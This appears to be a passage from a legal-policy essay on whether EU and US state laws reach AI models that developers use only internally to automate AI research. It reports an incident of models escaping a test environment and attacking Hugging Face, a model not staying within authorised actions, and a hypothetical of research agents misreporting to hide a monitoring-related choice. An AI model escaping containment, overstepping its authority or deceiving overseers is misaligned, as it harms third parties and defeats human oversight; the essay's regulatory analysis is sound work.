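Biology has better measurements of how one country's restrictions affect a science. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to existing cell lines. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money, so the policy made the research more expensive and awkward without banning it. A strict documentation rule would have a similar effect on AI research.

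Some scientists did leave. The best known was Roger Pedersen, who moved from San Francisco to Cambridge in England, although he announced his decision shortly before Bush announced the policy. *Research Policy and the Mobility of US Stem Cell Scientists* (Levine, 2006) found that American stem cell scientists were receiving more job offers from abroad than researchers in less controversial fields, but these offers did not lead to a mass departure.

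The research shifted more than the people did. *An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research* (Owen-Smith and McCormick, 2006) found that the American share of papers on human embryonic stem cells fell from about a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004. That could mean only that other countries were catching up, which they might have done under any American policy.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used a comparison field to separate the effect of American limits on stem cell funding from other causes. It compared papers that built on the founding discoveries in human embryonic stem cells with papers that built on the discovery of RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. RNA interference was about as new a field and had no special funding limit. If American research fell behind in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the funding policy was the likely cause.

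American stem cell research ran an estimated 35–40% below the expected level after the policy. Most of the loss came in 2001–2003, and then the field recovered. Researchers at elite universities drove much of the recovery, along with Americans who worked with partners abroad. A scientist in Boston could collaborate with a laboratory in a country with looser rules without moving there.

Universities also kept the restricted work apart, some by building laboratories with their own equipment so that nothing paid for with federal money was used on the newer cell lines. This was expensive, but cheaper than leaving the country or giving up federal grants. Splitting research can likewise be expensive for an AI developer but cheaper than leaving. In 2004, California voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research, which gave scientists a reason to move within the United States.

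AI laboratories depend on private money, so losing a federal grant would not affect them as it did stem cell researchers. They can also send an experiment abroad much more easily than a biologist can send living cells. For both reasons, AI research might respond faster than stem cell research did. But the pattern resembles what happened in Southeast Asia, where the work moved across the border while most of the people stayed.

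### The warning that rules drive research away

In a March 2025 submission to the US government, OpenAI's head of global affairs listed among China's advantages in AI its ability to benefit from "regulatory arbitrage being created by individual American states", because state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones (Lehane, 2025). This is OpenAI's most quoted statement on the subject, and it differs from technology companies' frequent claim that strict rules will push AI development to other countries.

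Nobody relocates in this account. The Chinese developers are already in China, and they gain because their American rivals have to spend time and money on compliance. That is a complaint about unequal enforcement, not regulatory arbitrage in the usual sense. Abiri describes it as a warning that arbitrage will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight, but the text doesn't go that far. Lehane was also asking Washington to shield companies from state laws on frontier models if they joined a voluntary federal programme.

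The complaint has some merit. If California slows its own laboratories by 10% and can't regulate DeepSeek, DeepSeek gains even if every Californian laboratory stays where it is. But this problem arises mainly with laws that bind only local companies. A rule triggered by sales applies equally to a Chinese developer that sells in the same market, though collecting a fine in Beijing may be harder.

OpenAI did warn about relocation the following month, in a submission on British copyright law that Abiri quotes. It said companies decide "where to train models based on regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance", and that talent will gather where training takes place. The claim about where companies train is plausible, and the Chinese developers in Southeast Asia support it. The claim about talent fits the evidence badly, since OpenAI's computers are in Texas and most of its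 researchers are still in San Francisco.

Abiri quotes Anthropic's warning to the US government that American developers "may be forced to relocate overseas", but Anthropic was writing about a shortage of electricity rather than regulation. He also mentions a survey in which 43% of British founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, but their complaints included a lack of capital and skilled staff. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. OpenAI later signed the Code of Practice and continued to sell there.

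Abiri's main reply is that regulation plays a small part in where companies choose to locate. He relies on Bradford, who blames Europe's weakness in technology mostly on fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets. The laboratories' locations fit her explanation. The Bay Area was ahead of Europe in AI long before the EU had an AI law, so the law can't have caused the gap.

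He also argues that developers would not escape regulation in China. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, including security assessments, and Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for approval. This is good evidence that Chinese developers are regulated, but it is less relevant to research. According to one of the Reuters reports he cites, the rules apply only to products for the public, so a Chinese laboratory can run experiments in-house without asking anyone for approval.

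The rest of Abiri's evidence is mixed. IBM reported that adopting standards for recording where data came from cut the time needed to clear outside data for use by 58%. These standards are close to a documentation rule, so the result suggests that keeping some records is worth the effort. But IBM chose the standards because they suited its business, and the figure is its own. Abiri also cites a survey about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies, in which 57% of institutional investors named clear regulation as the main driver of growth, though he presents it as early evidence on AI regulation.

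Abiri accepts that badly designed rules can do serious harm. He cites an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, with small banks hit hardest. So he and the companies disagree mostly about how often regulation does such harm. Neither side has data on a rule that requires a readable account of every experiment, because no government has tried one.

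On present evidence, Abiri is right that a documentation rule is unlikely to make a frontier laboratory move abroad. A company that moved would lose staff and possibly its supply of chips, and none of the moves described here happened because of paperwork. The companies have a better case that individual experiments would move. Chinese developers moved their training within a few years when they had a strong enough reason, and agents will make such moves easier. A rule that depended on the location of the computers could stop covering much of the research it was meant to cover, even if no laboratory moved.

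American states are the most exposed to laboratories moving away. A laboratory that moves from California to Texas needs no visas or export licences, and its computers may already be in Texas. How much it would gain depends on whether California's law applies to work done in the state or to the developer itself.

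## Whether the EU AI Act covers models used only inside the developer

A developer may be able to avoid the EU's documentation rules without moving its operations, by keeping a model for its own staff and never selling it. Making an AI system available only inside the organisation that developed it is called internal deployment.

The agents in the forty-experiment example might run on a model that the California laboratory has not released (the research model), which is helping to design another model (the successor). EU law could require a record of how the laboratory built one of them without requiring any record of the other.

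Developers often use models internally before releasing them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's finding that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. At forty experiments a night, the research model would run about 2,400 in two months.

Unlike California's SB 53, the AI Act does not expressly mention internal use. Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers such use, though he thinks it could cover most internal use in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. The question has had practical consequences since August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained powers to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026,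 *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

### Four readings in favour of coverage

The Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A system is a model together with the software and permissions that let it, for example, read the laboratory's code or start a training run. Pistillo finds four ways in which Article 2(1), which sets the Act's territorial scope, could cover a *system* that only its developer uses.

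One argument for coverage relies on the term "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A laboratory arguably does this if it lets researchers in a Paris office use its AI agents. The Act does not define "supply", but Pistillo takes it to mean making something available, as it does in other EU product laws. The use must also match the system's intended purpose, which is easy to show if the laboratory built the agents for in-house research.

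"Placing on the market" is harder to apply to internal use, because it requires a supply "in the course of a commercial activity". Pistillo borrows a definition of that phrase from the EU's regulation on products linked to deforestation, which includes use in a company's own business. A laboratory that gives its staff a tool for faster research is using it in its business. But few people would describe this as putting a product on the market, and Pistillo admits that his reading would leave almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

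He also relies on the rules for users and outputs in the EU, which could apply if researchers in Paris use the agents or work with their results. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes only personal, non-professional use, so it covers in-house research with the agents.

The words "own use" make the argument from "putting into service" the most convincing of these arguments. But none of the four arguments is enough by itself to require a developer to document how it trained a model, because that duty applies to general-purpose models, not to systems. A regulator would still have to show that the laboratory had placed the research model on the market.

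### From the system to the model

The Act's articles seem not to cover models used only inside the developer. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers who put systems into service, but it mentions general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release.

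Pistillo's best argument that the Act covers these models comes from Recital 97. A model can't run forty experiments until the laboratory connects it to code, data and computers, which makes it part of an AI system. When the laboratory lets staff in the EU use that system, it puts the system into service. Recital 97 treats a provider that builds its own model into its own system, and puts that system into service, as having placed the model on the market. The laboratory would then have to document the research model even though no customer had used it.

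One example is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini models. The company says the agent has made training those models more efficient.

Pistillo adds that leaving such models out would be odd, because the Act would then cover in-house systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on a company's most capable models. The legislature may have accepted this, though. Pistillo cites two legal commentators who describe the duties for general-purpose models as a "light" version of the duties for AI systems.

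Another sentence in Recital 97 poses a more serious difficulty. It says that the duties for models should "in any case" not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that this exemption applies even when the model is part of a working system. Pistillo quotes the sentence in a footnote but does not explain how his argument holds despite it.

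The argument for coverage and the exemption both depend on Recital 97, and a recital cannot override an article, as Pistillo notes about a different recital. If a court gave Recital 97 little weight, the laboratory would probably benefit, because the articles alone mention only models that a provider places on the market.

### What counts as essential

Pistillo also cites the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, which he quotes as listing a model "used for internal processes" among the examples of placing a model on the market. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* gives the rest of the example, under which an internal process counts only if it is "essential for providing a product or service to third parties" or has an effect on the rights of people in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* includes the same conditions.

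The guidelines match the exemption in Recital 97. A purely internal use counts as placing the model on the market if it is essential to providing a product or service to third parties or if it affects people's rights. Otherwise it is exempt. Some cases are easy to judge. A model that screens every customer's request before a chatbot answers is essential to the chatbot, and a model that ranks job applicants in Paris affects their rights.

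Designing the next model is a harder case because the answer depends on which product is meant. The research model is not essential to the chatbot already on sale, since European customers would get the same service if the laboratory switched off its agents. If the relevant product is the successor, the answer depends on how much of the work the agents did and whether people could have done it instead. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in 2026. That makes Claude very useful for building its successor, but Anthropic could presumably still build one without it, more slowly. A company whose agents led 90% of the work would find it much harder to argue that they were not essential.

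The wording fits the first view better, because "providing" a product normally means supplying it to people rather than inventing it. So the guidelines support covering AI research less strongly than Pistillo's quotation suggests.

The FAQ does not address research of this kind, and it leaves the authoritative interpretation of the Act to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission's spokesman claimed in April 2026 that the Code of Practice covers risks from services that might never reach Europe, but he was speaking about the commitments of companies that signed the Code. The Commission could take the same view of the Act itself, but the conditions in its guidelines would make that difficult.

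### Two exemptions for research

The Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(8) exempts work on a system or model before its developer releases it or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds for use in scientific research.

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before release or first use. This exemption covers work on the successor, which is still under development. The research model is already in use, so the exemption no longer covers it, even though the developer uses it to help build the successor.

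The boundary between development and use is not always this clear. According to a company document that Pistillo quotes, Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 to use while it was still training the model, so each snapshot was in development and in use at the same time.

It is also uncertain how much development the exemption covers. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, published an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis as *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025). That paper placed planning, pre-training and post-training outside the Act until the developer deploys the model. By May 2026, Pistillo wrote more cautiously that the exemption might cover all or only some of these activities.

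Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer builds and puts into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A general-purpose model that also drafts contracts for the legal department does not qualify. Recital 25 confirms that any other system used for research remains subject to the Act. It separately exempts "product-oriented" research, but only until the developer releases the resulting system or model, or puts it into service.

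The word "scientific" therefore has to exclude something, but the Act does not define it. A laboratory that trained a model only to do AI research would want to call that research scientific.

### A line borrowed from chemicals law

Pistillo looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals, which has separate rules for scientific research and product-oriented research. Scientific research means experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research means scientific work to develop a product or further develop a substance. In its guidance, the EU's chemicals agency gives the example of improving a production process in a pilot plant or at full scale.

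He takes two tests from this, the *scale* of the work and its *purpose*. Work on "model organisms", AI models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the failure, would count as scientific. So would much of the research into what happens inside a model. For example, OpenAI trained models resembling the outdated GPT-2, but with most of their internal connections set to zero to make their computations easier to follow. Work on making better use of a company's chips, or on a training method that fixes weaknesses in its current systems, would count as product-oriented.

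The two tests give different results for an AI system that designs its successor. The laboratory wants a better model to sell, so the purpose is product-oriented. But the forty experiments are small and run under controlled conditions, and the laboratory discards most of them, so they look much more like bench science than production. REACH does not seem to give either test priority, as Pistillo acknowledges.

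The exemption in Article 2(6) applies to systems and models, not to individual experiments, so it depends on why the laboratory built the research model and put it to use. If the laboratory did so to improve what it sells, running the experiments at a small scale should not make the model exempt. This is the most sensible reading, and under it a commercial laboratory would rarely qualify.

A laboratory could still use the research exemption in Article 2(6) to avoid the Act. The exemption covers "AI systems *or* AI models", so the laboratory could put a general-purpose model inside a system built only for research. Pistillo thinks the system might then be exempt even if the model were not. The laboratory could also describe the purpose more broadly. For example, an agent that studies why models make mistakes in long calculations might discover something general about how neural networks learn,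 which the laboratory could publish as science and use in its next model a month later.

Scale is a poor guide to whether work is scientific research for other reasons. The Large Hadron Collider is one of the largest machines ever built, and physicists use it for science. The Act also has no equivalent of the one-tonne limit, and if the EU added a limit on computing power, a laboratory could stay under it by dividing a large project into small runs.

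A company could also cite the General Data Protection Regulation, which describes scientific research much more broadly. One of its recitals includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research, and does not mention scale. The forty experiments would easily fit that description. REACH is still the better comparison because it separates scientific from product-oriented research, as Recital 25 does, but courts do not have to use it.

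### How far a release reaches back

When a laboratory sells the successor in Europe, the EU becomes entitled to information about work that was exempt when the laboratory did it. Arnold & Porter explain that a provider's duties apply throughout the model's life cycle, from the large pre-training run through all later development, deployment and use. A laboratory planning a European release therefore has to keep records from the start of pre-training, because it would struggle to reconstruct them later.

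For the most powerful models, some duties begin before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 operations of training computation. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice also promised to assess risks during development and to continue only if they judged those risks acceptable. But these duties apply only to models that will enter the EU market. A laboratory that never plans to release a research model there can argue that it doesn't have to notify the Commission.

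The forty experiments fall within the research model's life cycle, because they were a use of that model, but outside the successor's, because the agents ran them before its pre-training began. If the Act covered the research model, its provider's duties would have been in force on the night the agents dropped the thirty-eight changes.

Even so, the regulator would probably not learn why the agents dropped them. The research model's technical file would describe how the laboratory built it, and the safety duties would cover its dangers and any serious incidents, but neither would provide a record of the research the model carried out. The successor's file would include reasons for its main design choices, and if the agents made those choices, the reasons might come from the one-page summary they sent to the researcher.

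Two parts of the Code come closer. Both concern the Model Report, a safety document that signatories prepare for each of the most powerful models they bring to the EU market. Measure 7.1, which Pistillo quotes, requires the report to describe how the model "has been used", including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. Measure 7.3 requires a high-level description of how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models.

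Measure 7.1 concerns the reported model's contribution to other models. The successor's report would therefore have to mention the successor's role in designing the *next* model, but not the research model's contribution to the successor. That would belong in the research model's own report, which does not exist if the laboratory never brings the research model to market. Measure 7.3 could require the successor's report to mention the research model, but only if the laboratory intended to keep using the research model to improve the successor. Even then, a high-level statement of plans for six months might take up one paragraph.

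The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so signatories have to test for it in the models the Act covers. Pistillo points out that the models companies use for AI research are internal. If the Act doesn't cover internal models, a company could test for this ability only in the models it sells, even though the ability matters most in the ones it uses internally.

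So reach-back covers records of the product and at most a brief description of the AI researcher that helped make it. A legislature that wanted the researcher's own records would have to require them directly.

### Four cases

The table shows how these rules apply to the California laboratory, assuming that it has signed the Code and that the research model is powerful enough to fall under the Code's safety chapter.

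| Case | Does the Act cover the research model? | Record the EU could get |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use it only in the United States, and the results stay there | Almost certainly not | None |
| Staff in an EU office use it too | The system, probably; the model, only if the use is essential to a product or affects people's rights | At most, a file on how the laboratory built the research model |
| Its designs go into a successor that the laboratory sells in the EU | Not because of that sale | A file on the successor, perhaps with a mention of the research model |
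| The laboratory releases neither model | No, unless people in the EU use the research model or its results | Usually none |

In the American case, the Commission could plausibly rely only on the phrase "on the Union market", whose meaning Pistillo considers unclear. It could argue that a model in Texas is on the EU market if the model is essential to a product that Europeans buy. But that reading would extend "market" to almost any supply chain that ends in Europe. If the legislature had wanted that result, it could have mentioned production methods abroad, as it did for copyright in Recital 106.

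The case for coverage is strongest when staff in an EU office use the model, but this is also the easiest case for the laboratory to avoid. The laboratory could block the research model for staff in Paris while leaving it available in California, and would lose only the work those staff could have done with the agents.

When the successor goes on sale, a regulator might argue that the research model was essential to it, because the product now contains the research model's designs. This argument is stronger than it was before the release, but the research model would still be in Texas, and nobody would have made it available to anyone in the EU.

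Article 3(63) leaves a gap if the laboratory releases neither model. The article excludes models used for research "before they are placed on the market", which implies that they eventually will be. A regulator could argue that the exclusion therefore doesn't cover a model that stays internal permanently. But the regulator would still need another rule that brought the model within the Act, because falling outside the exclusion would not be enough.

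A chain of internal models makes the gap larger. Suppose the research model designs a better research model, which then designs a model for sale. The EU would get a file only on the model for sale. An important decision about how that model handles training data might come from an experiment two models earlier. The laboratory could have deleted the logs of that experiment by then without breaking the Act.

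### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Andrš quotes OpenAI's technical report, which found that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident". She uses the case to ask whether the AI Act covers models that a company deploys only internally.

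It is unclear whether any of the triggers in Article 2(1) applies. If OpenAI ran the evaluation in the United States for American staff, it did not put the model into service in the EU. An attack on someone's servers is also hard to describe as "output used in the Union", even if some of the servers were in the EU, because nobody there was using the output.

Article 2(8) might also exempt the evaluation as testing before release. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials outside a laboratory. Although the models reached the real world, OpenAI had planned a laboratory test.

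The more promising argument is that an internal process affected people's rights, which would remove the exemption in Recital 97. The Commission could argue this if the attack had exposed the private data of Hugging Face users in the EU. It would still have to show that OpenAI had made the model available on the EU market. The duty to document the model would also depend on an accident, so OpenAI could not have known in advance that it would need the records.

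Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office, but this does not show that the Act covers the internal model. OpenAI's phrase "broadest confirmed role" implies that other models took part, and if one of them was already on sale in Europe, its involvement alone could have made the incident reportable. A company might also disclose an incident as a precaution, especially if it was already public.

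The Commission could not have fined OpenAI at the time, because its enforcement powers began about three weeks later. Under the FAQ, the AI Office also presumed during that first year that companies following the Code were acting in good faith. The incident is therefore weak evidence of what the Commission would do now about an unreleased model.

An incident report also has a different purpose from a research record. METR's August 2026 investigation found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A regulator looking into the incident would want to know why those agents joined, but would have much less reason to ask why OpenAI chose a particular training method for the internal model, unless that method helped cause the attack.

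### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The model is a useful test case for the Act because OpenAI meant to sell it, unlike a model built only for internal research.

The Act may cover GPT-6.1 Astra even though OpenAI cancelled its release, depending on how OpenAI made it. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that the Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of that model's life cycle, not as the creation of a new model. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. If it made GPT-6.1 Astra by training GPT-6 Astra further, and if GPT-6 Astra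 was on sale in the EU, the Commission could treat both as one model that was already on the market. OpenAI would then have to update the technical file to cover the later work.

If OpenAI instead trained GPT-6.1 Astra from scratch, it is a separate model that has never entered the market. The name suggests further training of an earlier model, but companies number their models for marketing as well as technical reasons.

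The Commission may know something about GPT-6.1 Astra in either case. If OpenAI planned to sell it in the EU as a separate model and its training passed the threshold, the duty to notify would have arisen before OpenAI shelved the release. According to PPC Land, a notification includes the estimated training computation and the method of calculating it. The Commission would learn from this that the model existed and roughly how much computation its training used, but very little about why it behaved as it did.

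OpenAI can still use a model in-house after shelving its release. If OpenAI used GPT-6.1 Astra in California to help design a later model and then sold that later model in Europe, it would have to document the later model. But the EU would have no clear right to a record of how OpenAI had made GPT-6.1 Astra, or of the ideas that model had tried and rejected, unless it counted as part of GPT-6 Astra.

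## American state laws that bind the developer

California's SB 53 applies to a company that has trained a very large AI model, whether or not the company sells it, and some of the law's duties cover the company's internal use of that model. EU law gives regulators little claim to the records of a model that its developer never sells.

### Following the company instead of the product

A regulator cannot request documentation under a product-based rule until a product exists. An entity-based rule applies to the company itself, so its duties can cover both the research model that ran the forty overnight experiments and the successor that model helped design, even if the laboratory sells neither.

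The argument for this approach is that private research shapes later products. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment because a company's choices about its in-house systems determine which products exist later and how soon. An entity-based rule is also harder to avoid by rearranging the work, because the laboratory is still the same developer if it rents computers in Malaysia or cancels a release.

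A legislature has to define which companies a law covers, and companies can plan around the definition. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting the companies it controls and those that control it. New York and Illinois use the same figures.

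The forty experiments would fall far below the computing threshold. If each run trains a small model from scratch on 16 H100 chips for ten hours, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, all forty runs together take about 9 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. SB 53 still covers the laboratory because the laboratory has trained much larger models. If the runs instead fine-tuned copies of one of those larger models, the original training would also count toward the threshold, and each copy would itself be a frontier model.

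The revenue threshold is a bigger problem. SB 53's duties on internal risk assessment apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue. A laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing could spend billions on automated research without having to send California any summaries of its risk assessments. The leading laboratories earn far more than the threshold, so the gap matters mainly for a new company that plans to stay private for years. A threshold based on research spending would close it.

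Revenue is also a crude measure of danger. A retailer that trained one huge model for customer service would have the same duties as an AI laboratory, while a start-up with $400 million in revenue and a more dangerous model would have fewer. California's legislature accepted this knowingly. In its findings in SB 53, it said it wanted to spare smaller companies, but acknowledged that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation.

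A developer might also get a research model under the computing threshold by distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. New York's original bill covered distilled models, but the final law does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. SB 53 does not mention distilled models.

Kwon and Casper consider triggers based on what an internal system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive infrastructure. These would suit AI research agents well, but a regulator would have to trust the company's description of its agents. A threshold for the total computing power a company uses to *run* a model would be easier to check, though it might not track risk closely.

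### California's rules on internal use

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own models in-house, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally". The laboratory would therefore need a published procedure for approving the research model before its agents began running forty experiments a night.

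Kwon and Casper point out that the law does not define "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff using a model, the number of hours it runs, or how far the company depends on its results. A laboratory that gradually moves from ten experiments a week to forty a night might never reach a day when the review is clearly due.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. The office keeps them confidential, and they are exempt from the state's public records law.

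At forty experiments a night, the agents would run about 3,600 between quarterly summaries, and a summary could comply with SB 53 without mentioning any of them. The summary only has to cover *catastrophic risk*, which the law limits to incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model evading control. The agents' reason for dropping thirty-eight changes to the training data would normally have nothing to do with any of these.

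The developer must report a critical safety incident separately, usually within 15 days, and the state's reporting form has to include whether the incident was associated with internal use. Most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or other catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

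This exception is the part of SB 53 most likely to produce information about a research decision. If the agents dropped a change because it would have made the successor easier to monitor, and then gave a false reason in their one-page summary, the laboratory might have to report the deception. It would not have to report an honest mistake. The laboratory would also have to discover the deception, which is difficult without a readable record, and SB 53 does not require one.

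Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 protects staff responsible for handling critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee can reveal a risky model that nobody outside the company knows about, but cannot provide a written explanation of it if the company never wrote one.

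### New York's limit to models in the state

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on March 27, 2026 brought it close to California's law, with nearly the same provisions on internal use.

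The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to file a statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services, naming their owners and contacts, and to renew it every two years. They also pay for the office's work. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-risk summaries less often than every three months, whereas in California it can set its own reasonable schedule.

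Section 1425 limits the RAISE Act to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, so the law is less entity-based than it first appears. If the California laboratory sells a chatbot in New York but trains and uses its research model only in California and Texas, the law covers the chatbot but probably not the research model. New York would have a stronger claim over the research model if employees in a Manhattan office directed the agents, because the model would arguably be operating partly in the state.

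### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out that the law generally follows those of California and New York but is the only one to require an independent audit. Registration and some other duties begin on January 1, 2027, while the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer, from 2028, to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on frameworks, public reports and internal-risk summaries. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require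 the auditor to read the material at the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

In Illinois, an outside auditor could check a company's account against its own files. The auditor could ask for the risk assessment behind a summary and find that the company had never made one, or that the summary left out its worst result. California and New York receive summaries, but Kwon and Casper found no independent means of verification in either law.

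The audit checks compliance, but the laboratory writes most of the standards in its own framework. If the laboratory promised there to keep a readable account of every experiment its agents ran, the auditor could check whether it did, and Illinois could fine the laboratory for breaking the promise. Without that promise, missing accounts would not be a violation. A cautious legal department would therefore avoid promising more than the law requires.

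In Illinois, the developer must give state officials the audit report on request but can redact it to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, so officials can see less than the auditor does. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years. The law defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, so it is unclear how long this duty lasts for a company that has released nothing.

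| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit to activity in the state | None in the text | Applies only to models developed, deployed or operating there | Only for registration |
| Registration of large developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |
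| Maximum fine for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

### No duty to record each experiment

None of the three laws requires a developer to keep a traceable record of each step of automated research. Their retention rules cover only the unredacted versions of documents the developer has written and, in Illinois, the audit report. The laboratory could delete the logs of the thirty-eight abandoned changes the next morning, unless it had promised in its own framework to keep them.

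The state laws require less documentation than the EU does of how a company built a model. The EU requires a technical file that gives reasons for the key design choices, but only for models on the EU market. California's SB 53 covers a research model whether or not the laboratory sells it, but requires no equivalent file. If a law combined SB 53's scope with the EU's file requirement, a regulator could learn how the laboratory built the research model. The law would still need a separate duty to cover what the model's agents tried and rejected.

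New York could require more reporting without passing another law. Section 1429 of the RAISE Act allows the office to consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. This might cover a requirement to submit samples of research logs. A rule requiring a human account of every experiment would be far more burdensome than anything in the statute, and a developer could reasonably argue that the legislature never authorised it.

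### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper examined how the EU, California and New York laws and one federal proposal deal with internal deployment, and found the same weaknesses in all of them, including unclear scope. Scope is unclear partly because the laws separate research from use. An agent that designs a company's next model is research to the company, but it is also a working tool the company depends on. The California and New York laws expressly mention internal use, which removes much of the doubt, but some remains because the word "extensively" is undefined.

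The laws also rely on assessments at fixed points, although in-house systems keep changing. Customers want a model to behave the same way from week to week, but the company can give its internal version new training, tools and permissions every day. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January and then modifies it throughout February. By March the system could have very different abilities, even though the company judged each change too small to report. A quarterly summary limits the delay, but the system may have changed again by the time the regulator reads it.

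Regulators also cannot see which internal systems exist. Users, journalists and competitors notice problems with a released model, but not with one kept in a private data centre. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs to know a model's computing power and uses to show that the law covers it, but cannot demand those facts until it has shown this. New York's register partly solves this by identifying the developers, though it does not list their internal models.

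In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights from developers of advanced systems, much more than any of the state laws requires. The duty to participate in the department's evaluation program could include a company that uses such a system only for its own research.

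The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a system whose developer has not complied, and the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that the ban cannot be used to enforce the law against a system that never leaves the company. The company could break its duty to participate for years, and the government would probably find out only from a whistleblower or a later release.

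Kwon and Casper discuss more frequent reports, access to the underlying data and continuous logs, all of which would narrow these gaps. They acknowledge that continuous logging burdens the company and that the government would need experts who could understand the logs and keep them secure. Their analysis dates from January 2026, before Illinois added its yearly audit, which helps with verification but does little to keep up with a system that changes every day.

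### Whether leaving California would help

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a "person" who has trained a frontier model. It does not require that person to live, work or sell anything in California, and it does not mention where the training happens. A developer therefore cannot escape the law's wording by moving its computers or headquarters out of California. Read literally, the law covers a laboratory in Hangzhou that has trained a frontier model but has never had a Californian customer.

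California's courts would probably not apply SB 53 as broadly as its literal wording allows. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), the state's Supreme Court applied a presumption that California statutes do not govern events outside the state unless the legislature clearly meant them to. A company that had left California could argue that SB 53 shows no such intent. The state could reply that the law addresses dangers that cross borders and that the legislature deliberately did not limit the law's definitions to California.

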